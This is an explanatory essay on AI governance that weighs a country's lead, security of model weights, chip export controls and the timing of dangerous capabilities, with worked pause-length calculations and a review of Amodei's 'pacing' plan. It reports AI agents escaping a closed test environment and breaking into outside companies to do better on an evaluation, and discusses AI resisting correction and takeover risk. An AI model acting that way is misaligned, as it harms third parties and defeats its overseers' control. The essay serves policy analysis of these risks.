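# When AI Requires International Cooperation: Developer Security, Chip Export Controls and the Timing of Dangerous Capabilities

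## Why the need for cooperation depends on who is ahead, and by how much

A country can respond to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by regulating its own companies, making agreements with other countries, or both. How much it needs the agreements is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns its lead, meaning the number of months a rival would need to reach its present level of capability. A country that is a year ahead can pause for six months and still be six months ahead, provided that nobody copies its work in the meantime. If a country with no lead slows down alone, a rival will still develop the dangerous systems just as soon.

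### What the companies make, and where

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Each model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without needing the data, staff or months of work that went into it.

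Training also takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. The first and heaviest stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developers still need compute after that. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the largest developers' compute into research, training and inference (running finished models). So someone who steals a model's weights but owns few chips can run the model only on a small scale, and will have trouble building the next one.

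Models also spread without theft. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires access only to those outputs. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, since it needs that model as a teacher. But it can bring followers closer very cheaply.

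Most notable AI models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which ranked third. The list is hand-picked, and the count doesn't measure how many months separate the best American and Chinese models. Compute is distributed far less evenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

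### Four dangers

The leader may lose control of its own AI, which could pursue goals that its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. A government can do more about this danger by itself than about any other, because the developers are under its laws. It can require tests, forbid some uses, or order them to slow down. The size of its lead determines how much it can slow them without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he assumed the government would want to use its lead this way, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Their objection is fair, though it counts more against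 a particular government than against the value of a lead.

A rival may lose control of its AI instead, and the damage could spread beyond the rival's borders. The leader's own caution does little to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse, which holds that when several actors can each take a dangerous step and judge the danger differently, the least cautious one determines the outcome for all. The leader can still act indirectly, by trying to hold the rival back or by sharing its safety methods and hoping the rival uses them. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research because it raises the chance that whoever builds dangerous AI first will know how to keep it under control.

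Dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level hacking and help with biological weapons, can also spread to many users, some of them malicious. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons. A government can control what its own developers release. It can also use the months between the leader's first model with a dangerous capability and the first freely available one to repair software or prepare medical defences. But it cannot recall an open-weight model that a foreign company has published.

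The last danger is that the competition itself causes a crisis or a war, even if no AI gets out of control. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Automated weapons leave commanders less time to decide. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments may each think they are stronger. And a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip factories. They also give reasons for doubt. Governments may dismiss talk of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on data centres hard to imagine. One country can lower this risk somewhat through its own restraint, for instance by keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but it cannot convince its rival of that restraint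 without visible evidence. A long lead gives a country time to slow down safely, but it may also increase the risk of conflict, because a rival has more to fear the further behind it falls.

### Degrees of cooperation

Many arrangements are possible between an American project in pursuit of unilateral advantage and a system of control that includes China. Writers often present a stark choice between the two, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman do in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The table ranks the arrangements in between from least to most demanding.

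| Degree of cooperation | What the countries do | What each must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each sets its own rules and its own pace | Nothing |
| Incident channel | They warn each other when an AI system escapes control or causes an accident that could look like an attack | Very little |
| Shared testing standards | They test models for the same dangerous capabilities in comparable ways | That the tests took place and the results are honest |
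| Joint limits on the spread of models | They keep the weights of the most dangerous models from the public and from thieves | What developers release, and how well they guard the rest |
| Verified slowdown | They hold the growth of capabilities to an agreed pace | Where the large stocks of chips are, and what they are computing |
| Verified halt or joint development | They stop training beyond an agreed limit, or go beyond it only in a common project | The same, and that no secret project exists |

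A halt and a joint project share the last row because either one ends separate national work at the frontier. "Verified" means that the parties can check whether the others are keeping the agreement. The need for such checks makes the lower half of the table much harder than the upper half. An accident warning is useful even from a government one distrusts, but a promise to train more slowly is worth little unless someone can check that it is being kept.

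Some of the lighter forms of cooperation have precedents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The precedent for testing is between allies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the British and American safety institutes agreed to build a common approach and planned at least one joint exercise on a public model. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons.

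The entries further down the table are mostly proposals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes agreements that define which capabilities are too dangerous to spread, and early steps against secrecy, such as tracking the location of all AI chips or banning data centres in bunkers and submarines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with tracking and voluntary commitments, then moving to verified limits between the United States, China and others, and finally to a formal agreement. The best comparisons for joint development are outside AI: the International Space Station, which Russia and the United States run together, and ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor.

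Countries don't have to go through the degrees of cooperation in order. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that many kinds of cooperation are largely independent of each other, and that Cold War rivals cooperated substantially. Two governments could set up an incident channel without ever agreeing on tests. They could also limit the spread of models while racing as hard as before.

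### What decides how long a lead lasts

Developer security comes first because a breach can end a lead overnight. A rival that steals the weights of the best model has that model at once, and any slowdown by the leader after that benefits the rival. Distillation is slower and yields an imperfect copy. Rivals can also gain ideas by hiring the leader's employees, and they don't need to steal weights that have been published. But none of these routes gives a rival the leader's next model, or the chips needed to run the current one for millions of users.

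Governments can try to lengthen a lead with chip export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. A rival short of compute trains fewer and smaller models, and cannot make full use of what it copies. But the rival may get around the controls through smuggling or data centres in third countries, and over the years the controls may prompt it to build its own chip industry. They can also damage the relations an agreement would depend on. A policy that lengthens the lead may therefore make cooperation both less necessary and harder to achieve.

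The third factor is timing. The leader should reach each dangerous capability first, with its rivals following after a delay equal to its lead. If the leader gets there soon, it has to rely on today's security and export controls, and diplomats will have had no time to build anything better. If it gets there late, there is time to negotiate, but the lead could disappear in the meantime. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, would complicate this further, because progress could become so fast that a three-month lead would mean a difference in ability that used to take years to develop.

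### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For most of the past decade, this was a subject for academics and activists. That changed after a series of disclosures from the companies, which Axios lists in order in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity evaluation.

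A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They add that society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

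The AI workers are not asking anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they do not want a pause. They want the means of pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

More than 1,200 people signed the statement within a day or so, and the number was above 1,300 by August 4, when a US congressman endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories were a small share of the workforce. An early tally reprinted by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. But the list was remarkable for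 its seniority, and includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore better read as the position of much of the industry's leadership than as a protest by employees against it.

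Some critics thought it far too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, objected that phrases such as "security measures" make the problem seem solvable by ordinary means. Pressure from inside the industry still grew. In September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, as Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

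Martin describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown but none will go first without assurance about the others. The statement discusses companies and countries together, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise treats both as trapped in a race in which nobody can slow down alone. But a single US law could slow Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI on the same day, because all five are American, while no authority governs both the United States and China. Dean Ball, who signed the statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks a commitment between those two countries would be enough to begin with, and that others would follow. Whether the United States needs even that commitment before it slows its own companies depends on how far behind China is and how long it will stay behind.

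## How the three factors combine: published frameworks and a worked calculation

No government knows how well its developers will guard their models, how long a chip shortage will hold a rival back, or when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Some writers therefore recommend different strategies for different conditions. They disagree about which conditions matter most, and none of them estimates how long a lead would last if a government tried to use it. A short calculation can do so roughly.

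### Strategies for different conditions

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, begins with politics. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks how much people are willing to do to prevent an AI takeover, and how much time for safety work that would buy. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, which buys about ten years while capabilities grow slowly. Plan B assumes that the US government backs the effort without such an agreement and secures one to three years. In Plan C only a leading company is willing, and it has its own lead of two to nine months to spend. In Plan D the company mostly carries on as before, while a small team inside it works on safety with limited compute and almost no extra time. There is also a Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries. (The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan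 A", is a different document.)

With ten years, researchers could do a great deal of safety work before AI surpasses them. If the company had only a few months, Greenblatt would have it aim for a quick and possibly untidy handoff of the safety research to AI systems. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, and by July 2026 he had raised the figure for Plan A to about 19%. These are one researcher's judgements, but even with the revised figure, they imply that moving from Plan D to a strong agreement would more than halve the risk. His advice in October 2025, before the heads of the leading companies came out in favour of pacing, was nonetheless to work mainly on Plans C and D, because he also considered how likely each degree of political will was.

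Sullivan and Feldman (2026) write from a US policy perspective in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government before studying law. They ask whether AI will accelerate to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

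| Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What they would have the United States do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls to the limit, guard the weights, and perhaps seek mutual restraint |
| Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, share access with allies selectively, and slow down alone where safety requires it |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively, prepare for attacks, and work with China against wider spread |
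| Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| No | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily in research, adopt AI quickly, and keep export controls that don't obstruct sales abroad |
| No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the benefits widely |
| No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread American systems, and expect less from export controls |
| No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the standard abroad |

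Sullivan and Feldman are comfortable with the United States slowing down alone in only one of the four worlds with superintelligence, the one where copying is hard and China is not racing. But they expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. China could therefore start racing just when the US government was relying on it not to.

In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, easy copying shortens any lead, so a country gains less by slowing down alone. But it also brings the technology within reach of terrorists and rogue states, which threatens both the United States and China. Sullivan and Feldman think this shared danger might make a joint agreement more viable, though still hard to enforce. They suggest that officials choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check that the policy would not be ruinous in the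 worst of the other worlds.

The matrix leaves out how hard superintelligence would be to control, although Sullivan and Feldman mention that a later version might separate beneficial superintelligence from the dangerous kind. A government that needs six months to make superintelligence safe is in a very different position from one that needs six years, whatever China does. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) uses the difficulty of control as one of its two main variables, along with the time left before AI transforms society.

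SammyDMartin and his co-authors compare three strategies. In cooperative development, several companies and countries keep building AI but work together on regulation and defences, and none tries to dominate the rest. A country that pursues strategic advantage tries to develop advanced AI first, alone or with close allies, in a project under strict government oversight. A global moratorium stops development beyond a certain level until researchers can justify continuing. They favour cooperative development when AI is fairly easy to control and there is time to build institutions, or at any level of difficulty if the danger is far enough away. When the danger is less than about five years away, they think the temptation to race is too strong for cooperative development, and strategic advantage becomes more attractive if control is easy or moderately difficult. If control is close to impossible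 and the danger is less than ten years away, they prefer a moratorium, because it then makes no difference who wins the race.

Their comparison treats all three strategies as feasible, which makes the moratorium look better than it is. By their own account it is the hardest of the three to bring about, and a failed attempt that slows only the most careful developers could be worse than none. The comparison may also undervalue the moratorium, because each recommendation assumes that the government already knows how difficult control will be and how much time is left. A reader objected that even a modest chance that control will be very difficult should favour a moratorium, because a takeover would be so much worse than a delay. One co-author accepted that a model with proper probabilities would probably rate the moratorium higher than theirs did.

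SammyDMartin and colleagues also question whether a long lead reduces the need for agreements. They argue that if AI technology spreads easily, no country may gain a decisive advantage, and ordinary deterrence could keep the peace without strong treaties. If it spreads slowly while capabilities rise fast, large gaps open up between countries, the pressure to race increases, and agreements become more necessary.

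### What a lead buys

The calculation below illustrates how much time is at stake, using round numbers that are not estimates. Suppose a leader is L months ahead of its only rival, and both are moving along the same path at the same speed. At some point on that path, AI becomes dangerous. If the leader stops just short of that point, the rival catches up L months later, so the pause delays the first dangerous system by L months. A longer pause adds no further delay, because the rival will then build the system itself.

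Slowing down produces the same total delay as stopping. At half speed, the leader loses half a month of its lead every month, so the rival takes 2L months to catch up. By then the leader has made L months of progress, which puts it L months behind where it would have been at full speed. With a nine-month lead, the leader can stop for nine months or go at half speed for eighteen. Going at half speed gives safety researchers a series of slightly stronger models to study, but the leader also has to protect valuable secrets for twice as long.

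Now suppose that the rival may steal the leader's latest weights at any time, at a steady rate of h per month, and that a theft ends the lead at once. The chance that no theft has happened after t months is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Each further month of the pause counts only if the lead has survived until then, so the expected delay is the sum of these chances over the whole lead:

Expected delay = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

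| Lead at the start of the pause | No theft | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 9 months | 9.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 24 months | 24.0 | 14.0 | 5.0 |

At a rate of 0.05, which means roughly a 5% chance of theft each month, a leader has a 74% chance of going six months without a theft. At a rate of 0.2, that chance is 30%. The half-speed slowdown is more exposed to theft because it takes longer. With a nine-month lead, its expected delay is 5.9 months at the lower rate and only 2.4 months at the higher one.

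The expected delay can never exceed 1/h, however long the lead, which limits it to 20 months at the lower theft rate and 5 months at the higher. At the higher rate, lengthening the lead from nine months to 24 adds less than one month of expected delay. Keeping the nine-month lead and improving security until the theft rate falls to 0.05 adds three months. A government with badly protected developers should therefore spend its next dollar on security before trying to lengthen the lead.

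Nobody can determine the right value of h from the public record. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, but a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A rate of 0.2 would make a theft about 91% likely within a year. That seems high for ordinary times, but it may not be too high for a company that has announced it has the most powerful model in the world.

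Assuming that a theft ends the lead overstates the loss when the rival has few chips, because it could not make full use of what it stole. If one theft removed only half of the leader's remaining lead, and no second theft followed, the expected delay at L = 9 and h = 0.2 would be 6.6 months instead of 4.2. But spies can also take away a substantial part of a lead without getting the weights, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI*.

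### Chips, timing and how long safety takes

Export controls change L by slowing the rival. Suppose the leader is ahead by nine months of progress at its own speed, and a chip shortage holds the rival to three-quarters of that speed. If the leader pauses now, the rival needs twelve months to catch up. If both continue for another year before the leader pauses, the gap grows to twelve months of the leader's progress, and the rival needs sixteen months to close it.

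A slower rival also makes slowing down more useful than stopping. In the same example, if the leader stops at once, the rival catches up in 12 months. If the leader drops to half speed, it loses a quarter of a month's progress to the rival each month, so the rival takes 36 months to catch up, and the leader's own progress is delayed by 18 months. At three-quarters speed, the leader keeps its whole lead indefinitely. A leader that slows down must start well before the dangerous level and prevent theft throughout.

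*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, describes the catching-up in more detail. In the model, the follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so a follower that is now where the leader was six months ago takes twelve months to catch up. Many discussions of leads overlook the difference between these two periods. Comparing the release dates of similar models shows how long ago the leader was at the rival's level, but the length of a safe pause depends on how long the rival will take to reach the leader's level.

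Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then found that about 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion for the two numbers to fit together. His more informative result is that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. In this model, the shortage of compute accounts for well over half of the catch-up time. That shortage may not last. If both countries stopped for two years while their stocks of chips kept growing, closing the gap would take less than six months instead of twelve.

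For this reason, a government needs to plan around the lead it will have when its developers are about to build something dangerous, rather than the lead it has today. A nine-month lead that shrinks by one month every quarter will be down to one month in two years. If the government uses up its lead on today's manageable models, it will not have that time for the ones it fears. The essay *2028*, which compares two scenarios for AI leadership, suggests that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. With a theft rate of 0.2, even a 24-month lead would be worth only about five months.

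Gan's scenario also shows why a few months near the end of the process may matter more than many months early on. The scenario runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Because AI speeds up AI research, the first half of this progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in those last three months. That share is his own assumption, but anyone who expects AI research to accelerate sharply will want to save most of the lead for the end.

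Whether a lead is long enough depends on how much time safety requires. If safety takes three years of work, a leader that pauses alone must be three years ahead, and at a theft rate of 0.05 that lead would survive intact only 17% of the time. For better than even odds, the theft rate would have to be below 0.02. Greenblatt's ten years are even further out of reach for one country relying on its lead. Anyone who believes that safety will take several years therefore has to hope for an agreement or a way to force the rival to stop.

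There are two arguments against that conclusion. First, AI systems may do much of the safety research, so that nine months of work with them achieves what would have taken people years. Greenblatt's Plan C depends on this, and it requires the company to trust its systems with the research meant to show whether they are trustworthy. Second, safety may not have a threshold, and every month of research may remove some of the risk. Gan assumes that a year of safety research lowers the danger at each later level of capability by about 64%. At the same rate, nine months would lower it by slightly more than half and four months by nearly 30%. He fitted the rate to someone else's guess about how well a pause would work, but if risk does decline in this way, even a short lead is worth protecting.

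### What the calculation leaves out

In this calculation the rival does not slow down, so the leader's pause delays the first dangerous system but not the rival's, which still arrives L months after the leader's would have without the pause. The extra safety work helps with the rival's system only if the rival adopts it or the leader uses the time to build defences. Gan finds cases in which limiting the monthly risk that the leader's developers may take raises the overall chance of a catastrophe. The limit makes the leader less likely to cause one, but the rival catches up late in the process, when the systems are most dangerous.

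A rival might also stop voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can each change speed at any time, while safety improves at a steady rate that neither controls. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the risk is small, but racing is no longer in their interest if it is large enough. The leader then advances to a point of its choosing and waits until either safety or its rival catches up, much as in the calculation above. When the rival catches up, both may pause without a treaty, as long as they are not too far ahead of what is safe. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

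This is encouraging, but at some intermediate levels of risk both racing and restraint are stable, so two countries could end up in either. The model also assumes that the firms agree about the size of the risk, which Washington and Beijing may not. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when each side can hide its latest systems for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before the other responds.

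A rival might instead speed up. If the rival in the nine-month example responded to the leader's pause by working 50% faster, it would catch up in six months, and it might also put more effort into theft. Experimental evidence on this is limited, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were losing. They also took account of what their opponent had done in the previous round, so restraint by the leader might have some influence. These were people playing a game, though, and a government may behave differently because it has to consider ministries, generals and an election or a party congress. A leader that fears its rival will speed up may refuse to let its lead fall to zero. If it insists on staying three months ahead, a nine-month lead allows a six-month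 pause.

The right lead to use for L depends on who slows down. If a single American company pauses, L is its lead over the nearest American competitor, which may be only weeks behind. If a US law slows all American companies together, L is their lead over China. And if the United States and China slowed down together, they could keep it up only as long as they both stayed ahead of everyone else.

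## Slow down within a protected lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to slow its AI companies by up to the length of its lead over China, and to make that lead as long as possible. He would also seek an agreement with Beijing, but the United States would slow down without waiting for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out this plan, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added an outline for a US law.

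The plan's main attraction is that it could start soon. Congress can bind all the American frontier developers, and each company can take some of the steps without waiting for Congress. A treaty with China would need ways of checking compliance that don't exist yet. If dangerous systems are only a year or two away, a government that insists on acting jointly with China may still be negotiating when they arrive.

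### From staying ahead to slowing down

Amodei argued for chip export controls long before he argued for a slowdown. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones, he told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States, and now one in China, could build models at or near the frontier. He thought this made the controls more important than ever.

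Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes a full case for a lead. It argues that more compute lets a company run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, so an advantage in chips grows into a wider advantage in AI. It says Chinese companies have talented researchers and cheap energy but too few chips, and have stayed close by obtaining American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres and by distilling American models. Anthropic estimated that the American lead was then several months or more, and thought that closing both routes might raise it to between 12 and 24 months. It asked for tighter export controls, measures against distillation, and a push to sell American AI abroad.

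Anthropic also argued that a long lead would make AI safer. With Chinese companies close behind, American ones would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers also take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any results of safety evaluations. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of its AI, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

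In May, Anthropic was not proposing to use the lead to slow down. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which gives democracies time to write the rules and a stronger position in talks with Beijing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* introduced the idea of a slowdown three weeks later. Much of its evidence came from inside the company. In one regular test, Claude has to make a small AI training program run faster. The best model in May 2025 sped it up about three times, and the best in April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up four times. People still chose which problems to work on, but Anthropic thought that AI might eventually design its own successors, and that rare faults in today's models could then compound over generations until people lost control.

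Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. It expected to do so itself if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition was demanding because several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, be able to check on each other, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. One company could pause alone immediately, but that would mostly change which company was in front.

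The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. In the September plan, the democracies also slow down together while export controls protect their lead, without first waiting for China.

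Two developments had persuaded Amodei that this was urgent. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought extra time had become more useful. Researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous AI from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, whereas today's models misbehave in ways they can study. He thought "an extra year or two" of such study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

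### What Amodei asks for

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm it. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a less favorable view of pauses than Anthropic took in June.

In the first of his three steps, each company would give outside evaluators, for instance from the research organisation METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with evaluators by November. In a CBS interview, reported in Chinese by 龙玥 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei added that the evaluators could help set a limit by telling companies what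 speed they can keep up with.

In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Amodei's November outline for a US law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

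Amodei also wants the US government to hold China back. In September he called for stronger restrictions on advanced chips, distillation and model weights, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reports in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). In November he backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills before Congress. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's argument that the United States has ways of restraining China other than racing it, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

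The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei warns that China would gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States sharply limited its own AI expecting China to do the same, and China did not. Any agreement must therefore include strict verification. Guancha reports that he wants a global slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. In November he described the aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents. He told CBS that in the long run everyone should share a speed limit. He did not know whether that was possible, because being ahead gives such a great military advantage, but thought it worth trying.

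### When China's cooperation becomes necessary

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that how far democracies can slow down by themselves is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. So the United States needs China's cooperation only for a slowdown longer than its lead.

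Every measure Amodei proposes against chip smuggling, distillation or the loss of weights would raise this ceiling and delay the point when the United States depends on Beijing. His warning about a swarm implies that the slowdown should be under way by 2027. He says the three steps need not happen strictly in order, so China could be involved before the lead is gone.

He seems to need the controls to produce a long lead. He would like an extra year or two, and a lead of several months is too short for that if American companies stop and wait. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about right, but Anthropic said the United States might achieve that by 2028 if it acted at once. A shorter lead could be enough if American companies slowed down instead of stopping and a chip shortage slowed Chinese companies too, but the American companies would then have to keep their weights safe for much longer.

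It is not entirely clear how much of the lead Amodei is willing to use. Taken literally, his ceiling lets the United States keep slowing until China has caught up. But Reuters, as relayed by Guancha, understood him to mean that democracies should slow only as far as they can while staying ahead. *2028* supports the second reading, since it treats a neck-and-neck race as dangerous in itself. A government that accepts this argument has to keep part of its lead in reserve, and will need China's cooperation sooner.

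### Whether the lead would go to safety

Anthropic has used a lead for safety at least once. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so they could fix their software before the model's hacking capabilities became widely available. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the Firefox browser received more security fixes in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, which gave defenders a head start of about two months. They struggled to make full use of that time because the model found flaws faster than they could fix them. Anthropic also delayed only the model's general release, and did not say that it had slowed work on the next one.

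A lead over China does little to reduce competition among American companies. Anthropic argued in May that companies cut corners when a rival is close behind. If so, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have reason to cut corners because of one another even if China were two years behind. The second step of Amodei's plan is meant to deal with this. Without it, a longer lead over China could give American companies more room to race each other.

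Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier as part of a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers leads others to adopt them. He writes that this works best for the company in front, but concedes that being in front also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is pulling its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best existing practices are "woefully inadequate".

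The day after the September essay, President Trump said that he opposed slowing down and that whoever wins AI wins. By November, the White House had endorsed something like the first step in what it calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Embedded evaluators would show outsiders what the companies are doing, but development would slow only if a company or a government acted on what they found.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

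Much of the plan would be good for Anthropic's business. Export controls and measures against distillation weaken its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown that applies equally to every American company would tend to preserve their current ranking. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning in September, and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei himself says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

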